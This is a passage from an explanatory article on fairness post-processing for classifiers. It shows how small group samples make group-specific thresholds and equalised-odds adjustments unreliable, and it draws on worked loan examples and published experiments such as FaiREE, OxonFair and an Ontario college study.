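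For a single sample, the true TPR can be well above or below this average. It follows a Beta(33, 8) distribution, with a 95% chance of lying between 67% and 91% and a 43% chance of differing from 80% by more than five percentage points. More generally, if j of m positives score above the threshold and the threshold is set at the next-highest positive's score, the true TPR follows a Beta(j + 1, m − j) distribution, whatever the distribution of the scores.

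A developer can use this to estimate how well two thresholds will equalise the groups. Suppose the majority's threshold also has a measured TPR of 80%, based on 1,000 positives. The measured gap is zero, but the true gap averages about 5 points and has about a one in ten chance of exceeding 10 points. *FaiREE* (Li, Zou and Zhang, 2022) derives a formula for the chance that a pair of thresholds produces a gap above a given tolerance. On a synthetic data set of 1,000 examples, it found that an earlier group-threshold method, which assumes large samples, produced a TPR gap well above the limit set for it.

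The Beta distribution applies if the developer decides in advance how many positives should pass. Results tend to be worse if the developer instead tries many thresholds and keeps the one that looks best.

### Why the best-looking threshold is optimistic

A threshold can perform well on a sample because it separates the outcomes well or because of chance. Choosing the threshold with the best results favours both, but only the ability to separate outcomes carries over to new applicants.

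The ROC hull has this bias built in, because it keeps the points that chance has raised and draws straight lines over the dips where chance has lowered the curve. The effect is easiest to see with a useless score and a sample of two positives (P) and two negatives (N). All six possible orders of the labels are equally likely, and the true ROC curve is the diagonal, with an area of 0.5 beneath it.

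| Order, highest score first | Area under the measured curve | Area under the hull |
|---|---|---|
| P P N N | 1 | 1 |
| P N P N | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| P N N P | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| N P P N | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| N P N P | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| N N P P | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.73 |

The measured ROC curve is right on average, but its convex hull is biased upward, which makes a useless score look moderately informative. This bias shrinks as the sample grows, so it inflates a small group's hull more than a large one's. The developer may then choose the same pair of error rates for both groups, only to find that the small group's scores cannot achieve it on new applicants.

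Medical researchers have measured a similar bias in real data. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) pooled 100 studies of a depression questionnaire, with 44,503 participants. Of these, 4,541 had major depression, a base rate of 10%. The researchers treated the participants as a complete population, in which a cut-off score of 8 gave the largest difference between TPR and FPR, with a TPR of 80.4%.

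They then drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes and picked the cut-off that looked best in each sample. In samples of 100 people, with about ten cases of depression each, the TPR measured at that cut-off was on average 6.4 points higher than the population's 80.4%. The overstatement was 4.9 points with 200 people, 2.2 with 500 and 1.8 with 1,000. When the researchers instead used a cut-off of 8 in every sample, the average error was less than one point at every sample size. The measured FPRs were also within about a point of the true values on average, partly because there were nine times as many people without depression as with it.

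The chosen cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21 in samples of 100 and from 5 to 11 in samples of 1,000. Only 17% of the smaller samples and 33% of the larger ones led to the correct cut-off of 8. Levis and colleagues point out that many researchers conclude from such differences between studies that different populations need different cut-offs. But all these samples came from one population. A developer who finds different thresholds for two groups can make the same mistake.

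Error rates measured on the adjustment set will not reveal the problem, because the procedure chose the thresholds to make exactly those rates equal.

### How a small group's noise reaches everyone

Under equalised odds, an error in one group's estimates can change the decisions for every group. The bank's common point, an FPR of 40% and a TPR of 90%, depends on group B's results at a threshold of 50, where 108 of the group's 120 repayers passed.

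Suppose that only 105 had passed, with everything else unchanged. Group B's TPR at that threshold would have been 87.5%, and the bank would have compared these two corners:

- At an FPR of 40% and a TPR of 87.5%, the cost is 451 units.
- At an FPR of 15% and a TPR of 65%, the cost is 448 units.

The bank would have chosen the cheaper one. Group C's TPR would then be 65% instead of 90%, and 200 of its 800 repayers would lose their loans because three people in group B had lower scores, even though group C has 1,000 records of its own. If group B's true TPR at this threshold is 90%, the count would be 105 or fewer by chance in about one sample in five.

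The two corners cost the bank nearly the same, but they are very different for applicants. Such near-ties make the solution unstable. A developer can look for them by checking whether a small change in the counts moves the chosen point a long way.

Equal opportunity is less sensitive in this case because each group can keep its own FPR. The same three borrowers would lower the common TPR only from 90% to 87.5%.

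When groups share a single model, noise in one group's data can affect the others even without a fairness constraint. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) analyses a shared predictor in which a small or noisy sample from either group adds to a common estimation error. This error can harm one group more than the other because their features are distributed differently. Separate thresholds would normally confine a small group's noise to that group, but requiring equal error rates spreads it to the others.

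### Rare outcomes and rules that refuse everyone

Rare positives cause another problem, even when the developer knows every rate exactly. In the earlier example of adjusting yes-or-no decisions, the base rate was 50% and the best common point had an FPR of 0.3 and a TPR of 0.6.

At a base rate of 10%, the same point, with a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 40%, gives an error rate of 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 31%. Refusing everyone gives an error rate of only 10%, because nine people in ten are negative. A procedure that minimises errors will therefore refuse everyone. This satisfies equalised odds, so a report that lists only accuracy and the gap in error rates between groups would show 90% accuracy and no gap.

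The result changes if a wrongful "no" costs more than a wrongful "yes". With one unit as the cost of a wrongful "yes", the average cost per person is:

| Cost of a wrongful "no" | Refuse everyone | FPR 0.3, TPR 0.6 | Approve everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.10** | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.50 | **0.47** | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1.00 | **0.67** | 0.90 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 1.07 | **0.90** |

The cheapest rule in each row is in bold. If μ is the overall base rate, the classifier is cheaper than refusing everyone only when the cost of a wrongful "no", relative to a wrongful "yes", exceeds

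((1 − μ) / μ) × (FPR / TPR).

Here that is 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. Above 15.75, approving everyone becomes cheaper. The classifier is therefore worth using only between 4.5 and 15.75.

Equalised odds makes the collapse more likely. Before the adjustment, the better-predicted group had an FPR of 0.2 and a TPR of 0.8, so its classifier became worth using at a cost ratio of 2.25. At a ratio of 3, a developer without a fairness constraint would use the classifier for that group and refuse everyone in the other. Under equalised odds, the rule with the lowest cost refuses everyone in both groups.

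A score can be less affected by this than a yes-or-no decision. If some people with the highest scores are very likely to be positive, a high threshold can approve them with few false positives. But in a small group, only a handful of positives determine that part of the ROC curve.

Using balanced accuracy as the objective in Fairlearn avoids the collapse, because the common point scores 65% and either constant rule scores 50%. At a base rate of 10%, however, this objective implicitly gives a wrongful "no" nine times the weight of a wrongful "yes", which may not reflect the actual harm of each error.

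Sampling error can change which rule the procedure chooses when two rules have similar expected losses. At a cost ratio of 5, the classifier has only a slightly lower expected loss than refusing everyone. If the worse-predicted group has 40 positives and a true TPR of 60%, its measured TPR will be 52.5% or lower in about a fifth of samples. In those samples, if the FPR is still 30%, the procedure would refuse everyone in every group.

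### Intersecting attributes

A developer who considers race, sex and age together has many more groups, each with fewer people. In a data set of 10,000 people with a base rate of 10%, five racial categories, two sexes and eight age bands would give 80 groups. The groups would average 125 people and 12 or 13 positives each, and the smallest would have far fewer. In the census data that Lum and colleagues used, some combinations of race and gender contain fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one person.

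In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how large a group must be for any result to be statistically significant evidence that a model disadvantages it. They focused on demographic parity. If the model refuses half of all people, it must refuse at least nine members of a group of ten for the result to be significant. If it refuses 90% of all people, the group must have at least 35 members, even if the model refuses all of them.

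Testing for gaps in error rates requires larger groups, because only people with the relevant outcome count. If a model approves 10% of positives overall, a similar calculation for the TPR gives a minimum of about 35 positives in the group, or 350 people at a base rate of 10%. Finding no significant gap in a smaller group is therefore almost no evidence about whether the model treats the group fairly.

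Fixed limits on the gap between groups don't solve this. Ferrara and colleagues split data on American criminal defendants into training and test sets in 20 random ways and retrained a classifier each time. A rule that flags any demographic-parity gap above 10 percentage points flagged one small intersectional group in roughly half of the splits. In the census data, the same rule missed a small but statistically significant gap for a large group. Multiplying each gap by the group's share of the population prevents small groups from causing false alarms, but it can also hide severe unfairness towards them.

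Intersecting groups also complicate equalised odds, because the group with the lowest ROC curve limits all the others. If 20 groups each have 40 positives and the same true TPR of 80% at some known FPR, the highest measured TPR will average about 91% and the lowest about 68%, so a fair classifier will seem to have a gap of 23 points. Equalising the rates at that FPR will bring every group down to the lowest measured TPR, and about 12 of every 100 positives will lose a "yes" because of chance alone.

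## What happened to small groups in experiments

Group-specific thresholds that equalise error rates exactly in the data used to set them may not equalise them for other people. In several experiments with small groups or small data sets, little of the improvement carried over to new people, and sometimes the gap in error rates grew.

### Gaps that close in the adjustment set and reopen

Putzel and Lee (2022), in *Blackbox Post-Processing for Multiclass Fairness*, extended Hardt and colleagues' linear programme from yes-or-no decisions to outcomes with three or more classes, such as whether a law graduate passes the bar exam at the first attempt, the second, or not at all. For each group and each predicted class, the programme finds the probabilities of keeping the prediction or changing it to another class. With two groups, it sets 18 probabilities for three classes and 50 for five, so it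 needs more data than the yes-or-no version.

They applied the adjustment to a random forest's predictions on four public data sets. They first computed and tested it on the same records. They then computed it on 80% of the records and tested it on the other 20%, repeating this until every record had been held out. They measured the gap between groups by averaging the differences over all combinations of true and predicted class, which gives a smaller figure than the largest difference.

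| Data set | Records | Gap before | Gap after, same records | Gap after, new records | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, new records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 22,406 | 11 points | 0 | 1 point | 88% | 83% |
| Parkinson's disease | 5,875 | 4 points | 0 | 5 points | 93% | 82% |
| Cannabis use | 1,885 | 7 points | 0 | 16 points | 74% | 61% |
| Obesity | 1,490 | 5 points | 0 | 7 points | 78% | 41% |

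In the three smaller data sets, the adjustment widened the gap between groups for new people and made predictions about them less accurate. A developer who checked only the adjustment set would have seen a perfect result each time. The cannabis data come from the same drug survey in which Awasthi and colleagues saw a gap grow even with correct group labels.

The bar exam data had both the most records and the largest initial gap. In the other three data sets, the gap was small to begin with, so noise could easily outweigh the little there was to gain. Four data sets are too few to separate these explanations. The obesity result also looks too bad to be due to sampling error alone. Accuracy was 73% on the records the programme used and 41% on new ones, although the programme had about 120 records on average for each combination of group and class.

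Putzel and Lee also built 117 artificial data sets of 1,000 people each and ran eight versions of the adjustment on each one. In the data sets with three groups, making two groups much smaller than the third lowered accuracy by a further 7%, but lowered the average true positive rate by only about 1%. Poor initial predictions for a minority did more harm. When the programme counted all errors equally, 30% of its solutions never predicted at least one of the classes. Giving each combination of group and outcome equal weight reduced this to 0.2%, but lowered accuracy somewhat. These runs measured how useful the adjusted predictions were, but did not test whether the gap between groups stayed closed for new people.

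### Shrinking the minority's sample

In the simulations described earlier, Akpinar and colleagues deleted some of the minority's positives from training sets of 300, 3,000 or 30,000 people. The minority made up 20% of the population, and positive and negative outcomes were about equally common in both groups. Random noise reversed 40% of the recorded outcomes. The researchers used Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer for the Hardt procedure, ran each setting 50 times and tested the results on unaltered data.

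The minority did worse than the overall averages suggest. With 300 training examples and 90% of the minority's positive examples deleted, the model from fair training agreed with the best possible classifier on only about 64% of minority cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Group thresholds gave similar results.

The procedure sometimes could not compute thresholds, because it needs predictions of both classes in every group. A training set of 300 contains about 60 minority members, of whom about 30 are positive. Deleting 90% of these positives leaves about three, and deleting 95% leaves one or two. Five of the 50 runs failed for this reason at 90% deletion, and eight failed at 95%. Akpinar and colleagues left the failed runs out of their averages, which makes the method look better than it was. A failed run alerts the developer to the problem, but with three positives the procedure may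 run normally even though its estimate of the minority's TPR is based on three people.

In another experiment, researchers deleted minority members from a training set of 30,000, regardless of outcome. With moderate deletion, the classifier produced by fair training still agreed with the best classifier on over 90% of minority cases. At 99% deletion, which left about 60 of the original 6,000 minority members, agreement fell to 69% despite the roughly 24,000 majority examples. Group thresholds again gave similar results, provided that base rates were equal.

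Even with 30,000 training examples, fair training agreed with the best classifier on just 42% of minority cases when 80% of the majority but only 50% of the minority were positive. Group thresholds generally did worse than fair training for the minority when base rates differed, and also did worse when one feature was missing for many minority members. Akpinar and colleagues explain that fair training could accept a small gap between groups in return for accuracy, while the thresholds had to remove the gap entirely. A tolerance like Cruz and Hardt's might have reduced this disadvantage.

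Each simulation used the reduced data both to fit the model and to set the thresholds, so a poor result could come from either. To isolate the effect of the thresholds, an experiment would have to keep the model fixed, shrink one group's adjustment set step by step, and report the gap both on that set and on new people. No published experiment seems to have kept the model fixed while varying a group's size. Putzel and Lee kept the predictions fixed but did not vary the size of a group in their real data.

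*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) removes part of one subgroup's data and measures how well a model performs for that subgroup, though it does not use the Hardt procedure. Performance tended to improve as more of the data remained. Results were most erratic on two data sets, one of them German credit records, in which the subgroup had only one or two members. Some of the reduced samples contained nobody from the subgroup, so accuracy for that subgroup could not be measured.

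### Tiny groups in the test data

A small group also makes it hard to check whether an adjustment worked. Narla applied ThresholdOptimizer to the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, with six racial groups. The test set of 1,235 people included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. For the gradient boosting model, the adjustment reduced the equalised-odds gap from 100 percentage points to 66. Leaving out groups of fewer than 30 people lowered the initial gap from 100 points to 30, so eight defendants accounted for most of it.

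At least one of these tiny groups had the highest or lowest rate in every COMPAS result. The random forest's gap seemed to grow from 69 points to 73 after the adjustment, but a few people could account for the change, because one changed decision in a group of seven moves an error rate by at least 14 points. In the census data, 30 people in two small groups also affected the results for a test set of 20,000.

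Narla repeated the before-and-after comparison without the tiny groups only for demographic parity, so the results do not show how equalised odds would have performed. Excluding those groups reversed some of the conclusions. In the census data, the gap in the gradient boosting model's approval rates had appeared to grow from 30 points to 37, but among groups of at least 30 people it fell from 30 to 8. A minimum group size makes the measurements more stable, but the developer learns nothing about the people in the excluded groups.

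In a second check, Narla compared setting the thresholds on the model's training records, as before, with setting them on records held back from training. A random forest almost memorises its training data, so its scores look much more accurate there than they will for other people. In a data set of 395 students, thresholds set on training records widened the forest's demographic-parity gap between the sexes from 24 points to 36, while thresholds set on held-back records reduced it to about 1 point. The other two types of model improved less with held-back records than with training records, so the choice matters most for models that memorise. Holding records back also leaves fewer for training when a group is small.

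Accuracy figures can also be misleading. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) reports tests in which threshold adjustment under equalised odds lowered accuracy in the worst-served intersectional group by an average of 13.3 points, but lowered balanced accuracy by only 3.2 points. The adjustment had maximised balanced accuracy, while the comparison models used their ordinary thresholds. Much of the accuracy loss therefore came from a different balance between false positives and false negatives, rather than from worse predictions for that group.

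### An early warning system at an Ontario college

*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied a public college in Ontario, Canada, that relies on a vendor's software to predict which new students will not finish their programmes. Advisors use the predictions to decide whom to contact. The college cannot change the model, only how it uses the scores. McConvey and colleagues tested six methods that adjust a model's outputs, including the bias-score method of Chen, Klochkov and Liu, but not the Hardt procedure itself.

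The data covered 168,550 first-semester students from 2008 to 2023. The researchers could not experiment on the college's own system, so they trained a substitute of the same general type, and its exact error rates may differ from those of the real system. They used half the records for training, a quarter to calibrate the scores and configure the methods, and the remaining 42,138 for testing.

In this study, a "positive" is a student predicted to succeed, which the college defines as completing the programme within the allowed time. Advisors do not contact these students. A false positive is a struggling student whom nobody contacts, and a false negative is a student who would have managed alone but takes up an advisor's time.

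The college recorded gender as female, male or unknown. The "unknown gender" group had 154 students, of whom 42 were in the test set. It combined students with non-binary identities, those who chose "other" or preferred not to say, and those with missing data. The published rates fit 18 students who succeeded and 24 who did not, so they are easier to judge as counts:

| Method | Predicted to succeed, of 18 who did | Predicted to succeed, of 24 who did not |
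|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model without adjustment | 12 | 7 |
| One tuned threshold for all groups (GetFair) | 13 | 10 |
| Separate model for each group (decoupled classifiers) | 12 | 7 |
| Relabelling borderline cases (reject option) | 13 | 10 |
| Reversing decisions with high bias scores | 18 | 16 |
| Correcting decisions with a second model (bias mitigation) | 12 | 7 |
| Equal shares of positive predictions (conformal method) | 13 | 8 |

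Three of the methods raised the group's TPR from 0.667 to 0.722, which means one more student was correctly classified. Two of them, GetFair and the reject option, also moved three struggling students off the advisors' lists. The 95% interval for the original TPR runs from 0.43 to 0.88, so a gain of one student is no evidence that a method helps this group.

The sample is too small for choosing among corrections, but it is large enough to suggest that the unadjusted model served the unknown-gender group badly. The TPR was 97% for women and 93% for men. If the true rate for the unknown-gender group were also 93%, the chance of the model correctly identifying 12 or fewer of its 18 positive cases would be only about one in a thousand.

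The bias-score method reached a TPR of 100% for this group and over 99% for women and men by predicting success for nearly everyone. Of the 24 students in the group who did not succeed, 16 would have received no call from an advisor, compared with 7 before. Among women, the FPR rose from 56% to 84%. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for improvements in which the reported gap shrinks while the errors students experience stay the same or get worse.

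The study's bootstrap interval for this perfect TPR runs from 100% to 100%, because resampling 18 correct predictions can only produce correct predictions. An exact binomial interval would start at about 81%. A zero-width bootstrap interval in a tiny group therefore does not show that the estimate is certain.

The conformal method set a threshold for each group so that it predicted success for about half the group's members. The unknown-gender group then had a higher true positive rate (TPR) than women or men, but mainly because the TPR had fallen from 97% to 59% for women and from 93% to 64% for men. The college would have had to contact about half its students, far more than its advisors could handle.

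### Rules that single out small groups

McConvey and colleagues implemented one of the six methods, decoupled classifiers, so that it predicts "no" for every member of any group with fewer than 20 examples. This rule evidently did not affect the unknown-gender group, whose predictions did not change. If the group had been slightly smaller, the rule would have reduced both its TPR and its FPR to zero and sent every student in it to an advisor. A bank with the same rule would refuse every applicant from a small group, including those it had previously approved.

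Two other methods, the reject option and bias mitigation, need to know which group is disadvantaged. The researchers' versions chose the smallest group. This was a plausible guess for gender, but for residency it picked out international students, who made up 17,738 of the 42,138 students in the test set. The model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. Both methods then gave international students still more favourable predictions:

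| Method | Domestic: FPR, TPR | International: FPR, TPR | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model without adjustment | 43.8%, 92.1% | 56.3%, 98.1% | 12.5 points |
| Reject option, favouring the smaller group | 38.4%, 88.3% | 58.2%, 98.3% | 19.8 points |
| Bias mitigation, favouring the smaller group | 43.8%, 92.1% | 77.3%, 99.0% | 33.5 points |
| Reject option, favouring the group with fewer positive predictions | 49.9%, 94.8% | 46.2%, 95.7% | 3.7 points |

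Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students. The published rates imply that about four in five of these students did not succeed. It is therefore doubtful that a prediction of success helped them, since it meant that advisors would not contact them. The method had a similar effect on the smallest age group, 778 test students of unknown age, whose false positive rate rose from 37% to 67%.

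McConvey and colleagues then reran both methods, favouring the group with the lower share of positive predictions. The reject option narrowed the gap, although more struggling domestic students went unnoticed. Bias mitigation changed nothing, because its case selection worked only when the favoured group was a minority. The researchers warn that a low share of positive predictions does not prove disadvantage either.

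The Hardt procedure would not make this mistake, because it compares measured error rates and does not require anyone to specify which group is disadvantaged. But if it had used the same quarter of the records as the other methods, it would have estimated the unknown-gender group's error rates from about 40 students. Exact equalised odds would then have restricted tens of thousands of women and men to error rates that appeared achievable for those 40 students.

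### The same failure in fair training

Fair training also relies on error rates measured in a sample, so it can fail in the same way. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, trained a linear model on the Adult data set of American census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They required the TPR among Black people, white people, women and men to each be at least 95% of the overall TPR. The training set had 34,189 records, but only 345 were for Black people who earned more than $50,000. The validation set, which the researchers used to choose the model's settings, had 42 such records, and the test set had 179.

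One of their algorithms produced these results, where the shortfall is the largest amount by which any group missed its required TPR:

| Model | Shortfall in training | Shortfall in validation | Shortfall in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the constraint | 8.0 points | 6.0 points | 5.6 points |
| With the constraint | 1.8 points | 0.2 points | 5.6 points |

The constraint seemed to work on the validation data, but on the test data the model did no better than the unconstrained model. With 42 positives, one person changes the TPR by 2.4 points, and the standard error can be almost 8 points. A shortfall of 0.2 points in that sample is therefore compatible with a much larger one in the population. Cotter and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the small number of Black people with positive outcomes.

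Some other algorithms in the same experiment did carry over to the test data, with shortfalls of less than one point. With so few positives, luck may explain some of the difference between the algorithms.

The worst case in the paper was a Google task of deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same business. The model had to reach a TPR of at least 95% in each of 16 countries, some with very little data, and meet a few other requirements. For the paper's new algorithms, the largest violation ranged from 0 to 9.5 points in training and from about 7.5 to 19 points in testing. An older approach generalised better to the test data but made more errors overall. In two other Google tasks, with 420,000 and about 1.3 million training examples, training and test performance were much closer.

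## Methods that allow for small samples

Ordinary threshold adjustment treats the error rates in the adjustment set as the true ones. Several methods drop that assumption, but they cannot add information that the small group's records lack, so the reliability each one gains comes with a drawback, usually lower accuracy or more bias.

### Thresholds that probably meet the tolerance

FaiREE, a method by Li and colleagues for two groups, rejects thresholds whose true gap might be too large. The developer supplies a trained model and labelled records, and chooses a tolerance α for the true gap and a small probability δ of exceeding it. For equal opportunity, the procedure has three steps:

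1. Score everyone and sort the scores within each cell.
2. Treat each pair of positives' scores, one from each group, as a possible pair of thresholds. Calculate the chance that the true TPRs at these thresholds differ by more than α, and discard the pair if the chance exceeds δ.
3. Estimate the error rate of each remaining pair and choose the lowest.

In the second step, Li and colleagues estimate the chance of an excessive gap by drawing 1,000 random values from the Beta distribution given earlier for a threshold's true TPR.

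For the third step, let n₁ₐ and n₀ₐ be the numbers of positives and negatives in group a, and let k₁ₐ and k₀ₐ be how many of them score at or below the threshold. With n records in total, the estimated error rate is

Σₐ [ k₁ₐ/(n₁ₐ + 1) · n₁ₐ/n + (1 − k₀ₐ/n₀ₐ) · n₀ₐ/n ].

The first term counts positives who are refused, and the second counts negatives who are approved. To save time, FaiREE can pair each threshold in the first group with only one threshold in the second, the one that would be most accurate if the scores were true probabilities.

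For equalised odds, the second step also calculates the chance that the FPRs differ by more than α. The two chances together must not exceed δ.

Li and colleagues prove that at least one pair qualifies for equal opportunity if each group has at least log(δ/2)/log(1 − α) positives. For equalised odds, δ/4 replaces δ/2, and the minimum applies to all four cells. With a tolerance of 10 points and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the minimums are:

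| Criterion | Minimum in each group | People needed at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 36 people | 36 |
| Equal FPRs | 36 negatives | 40 |
| Equal opportunity | 36 positives | 360 |
| Equalised odds | 42 positives and 42 negatives | 420 |

Halving the tolerance to 5 points roughly doubles the minimum for equalised odds, to 86 per cell.

Li and colleagues call the condition both necessary and sufficient, but a cell smaller than it requires can be enough. If the other group has 1,000 positives, some pair of thresholds can qualify for equal opportunity with about 15 positives in the small group. With 10, no pair qualifies, because even the best one has about a one in eight chance of a gap in true positive rates above 10 percentage points. The developer then has to loosen the tolerance, accept a higher δ or find more positives.

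A qualifying pair may also be useless. Pairs qualify most easily when the threshold is near a group's highest or lowest positive score, because the TPR there is close to 0% or 100% and varies little between samples. With 40 positives in one group and 1,000 in the other, only pairs with TPRs above roughly 87% or below roughly 13% qualify. A pair with a target TPR of 80% in both groups does not qualify, because its true TPR gap has about a one in ten chance of exceeding 10 points.

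The bank's smallest cell, defaulters in group B, has 80 people, well above the minimum of 42. Yet its thresholds of 60 for group C and 52 for group B do not qualify, because the measured gap is 5 points but the chance that the true gap exceeds 10 is more than one in four. The pairs that qualify either refuse about 60% of repayers or more, or approve over four fifths of defaulters. The cheapest of them costs the bank a little over 600 units, compared with 362 for the thresholds of 60 and 52. Those thresholds would qualify if the bank raised its tolerance to about 16 points.

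The guarantee covers each pair separately, so choosing the most accurate pair weakens it. Under the theorem, keeping the overall failure rate at 5% requires dividing δ by the number of candidate pairs. With 40 candidates, this raises the minimum sample size for equalised odds from 42 to 77 per cell.

### How FaiREE performed

Li and colleagues compared FaiREE with the Hardt procedure on synthetic and real data, using 500 random splits for each real data set. Each gap reported below is a 95th percentile, meaning that the gap on test data was no larger than this in 19 of every 20 runs.

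| Data | Method | Tolerance | TPR gap | FPR gap | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 1,000 records | Hardt | 0 | 14.6 points | 11.0 points | 47.2% |
| | FaiREE | 12 points | 10.8 points | 8.4 points | 56.2% |
| German credit, 1,000 records | Hardt | 0 | 17.9 points | 23.5 points | 70.7% |
| | FaiREE | 10 points | 8.4 points | 9.7 points | 72.1% |
| COMPAS, 5,278 records | Hardt | 0 | 10.1 points | 4.7 points | 62.9% |
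| | FaiREE | 10 points | 9.0 points | 9.2 points | 65.4% |

FaiREE stayed within its tolerance on all three data sets. Its accuracy advantage over the Hardt procedure is less impressive, because that procedure targets a gap of zero. Cruz and Hardt's relaxed version, with the same tolerance, would have been a fairer comparison. The German result also looks a little too good, because a test set of 200 contains only about 60 people with bad credit. With so few, chance alone should often push the measured FPR gap above 10 points, unless the rule approved nearly all of them.

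The loss of accuracy is clearer for equal opportunity, where both methods had the same tolerance. On the synthetic data, with a limit of 8 points, the earlier method that assumes large samples had an average TPR gap of 11.7 points and an accuracy of 66.3%. FaiREE had an average gap of 2.8 points and an accuracy of 62.1%.

On census income data, tightening the equalised-odds tolerance from 10 points to 7 reduced FaiREE's accuracy from 84.5% to 51.2%. About three quarters of the people in these data earn less than $50,000, so predicting a low income for everyone would have been more accurate. The average TPR gap was only 0.2 points, which suggests that FaiREE selected thresholds that nearly all high earners pass. FaiREE uses one threshold per group without randomisation, so it has few ways to meet a strict tolerance on both error rates.

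### Records that the model has not seen

All these calculations assume that the scores in the adjustment set are representative of the scores new people would get. Scores on training records are not, because training fits the model to chance patterns in those records as well as to real ones.

Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *OxonFair*, show what can go wrong. They used Fairlearn's fair training to equalise TPRs for three models that were flexible enough to memorise their training data. All three were 100% accurate on that data, so both groups had a TPR of 100% and there was nothing to correct. On new data the models made mistakes, and the gap appeared. OxonFair, the toolkit that the paper introduces, chose its thresholds on held-out records instead:

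| Model and data | Fairlearn gap: training | Fairlearn gap: new data | OxonFair gap: held-out records | OxonFair gap: new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, census income | 0 | 8.8 points | 2.0 points | 1.1 points |
| Random forest, census income | 0 | 7.5 points | 1.6 points | 3.3 points |
| XGBoost, heart attack patients | 0 | 11.8 points | 0.6 points | 2.9 points |

Accuracy on new data was the same for both methods with the first two models. With the third, it was 87% for OxonFair and 89% for Fairlearn.

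OxonFair sorts each group's scores and keeps running totals of positives and negatives, which give the errors at every threshold in a single pass. It then tries combinations of thresholds across groups and picks the one that does best on the developer's objective while meeting the fairness constraint. If no combination meets the constraint, it returns the one that comes closest. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of groups. With 100 thresholds per group, it rises from 10,000 for two groups to 10 billion for five. The constraint can also be a minimum TPR for every group, which Mittelstadt and colleagues proposed as an alternative to levelling down.

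According to Delaney and colleagues, Fairlearn does not support held-out data. A developer can still train the model first and then fit ThresholdOptimizer on records not used in training, as Narla did.

Setting the thresholds on held-out records removes the error from memorisation, but leaves fewer records for each step. If a group has 40 positives and the developer reserves half for the thresholds, the margin of error for a TPR of 80% grows from 12 points to 18, and only 20 positives remain for training the model. If the developer also wants a separate test set, an equal split gives each of the three sets about 13 positives, and the margin grows to about 22 points.

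Cross-validation lets the developer use all 40 positives to set the thresholds. The developer divides the records into five parts and scores each part with a model trained on the other four, so every record gets a score from a model that was not trained on it. The developer then trains one final model on all the records and applies the thresholds to its scores. This introduces a small bias, because the final model is trained on more data than the other five and its scores may be distributed differently. Delaney and colleagues note that IBM's AI Fairness 360 uses cross-validation for its group thresholds, but supports only two groups.

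Fair training can use held-out data as well. In the method of Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, one algorithm fits the model on a training set by minimising

prediction loss + Σᵢ λᵢ · (violation of constraint i).

A second algorithm sets the weights λᵢ using only a separate validation set, giving more weight to constraints that the current model violates on that set. The two algorithms alternate, and the result is a random mixture of the models they produce.

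The model may have millions of parameters, but the validation set is used to fit only one weight per constraint, plus a weight for the loss in the version that Cotter and colleagues analyse. Their bound on the constraint violation therefore depends on the validation set and not on the complexity of the model. However, their bound on the loss includes sampling error from both the training and validation sets. Woodworth and colleagues train a model on one data set and correct it on another to equalise odds. The method extends this idea to other constraints.

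Cotter and colleagues' method requires control over how the model is trained, as well as labelled outcomes in both the training and validation sets. It also cannot make estimates from a small validation cell precise, such as the cell with 42 positives in the census experiment described earlier.

### Borrowing from other groups

A small group's own records give a noisy estimate of its error rates. The records of all groups together give a precise estimate, but mostly of other people's error rates. Shrinkage combines the two:

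shrunken rate = w · (group's rate) + (1 − w) · (pooled rate), with w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

Here s is the standard error of the group's rate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups. The pooled rate gets more weight when the group's own rate is noisier.

Suppose a group with 40 positives has a measured TPR of 65% at some threshold, and the pooled TPR is 80%. If s is 6.3 points and τ is 5, then w is about 0.38 and the shrunken TPR is 74%. If the group's true TPR is 65%, this estimate is about 9 points too high on average, and a developer who relies on it will correct too little. Shrinkage biases every estimate towards no difference between groups, but it also reduces the standard error, here from 6.3 points to 2.4. The typical error is smaller as long as the group's true TPR is within about 9 points of the pooled one.

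The developer also needs a value for τ. The variance correction by Lum and colleagues provides one when there are many groups. Data from only two groups contain almost no information about τ, so the developer then has to assume a value.

The bank can also shrink a group's threshold itself toward the shared one. For equal opportunity, it lowered group B's threshold from the shared 60 to 50. With a weight of one half on each value, the threshold would be 55. Group B's TPR would then be 77.5%, which leaves half of the original 25-point gap.

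Under equalised odds, one group's noisy ROC curve can restrict every group. The developer can reduce this noise by shrinking the small group's whole curve towards the pooled curve, replacing the group's true and false positive rates at each threshold with a weighted average of its own and the pooled rates. This protects the other groups from changes caused by a few people's scores. But if the score is less informative about the small group, the combined curve will be too high, and the developer may choose a pair of error rates that the group cannot achieve. Fitting a smooth curve to the group's own scores avoids this bias, but introduces another if their distribution does not have the assumed shape.

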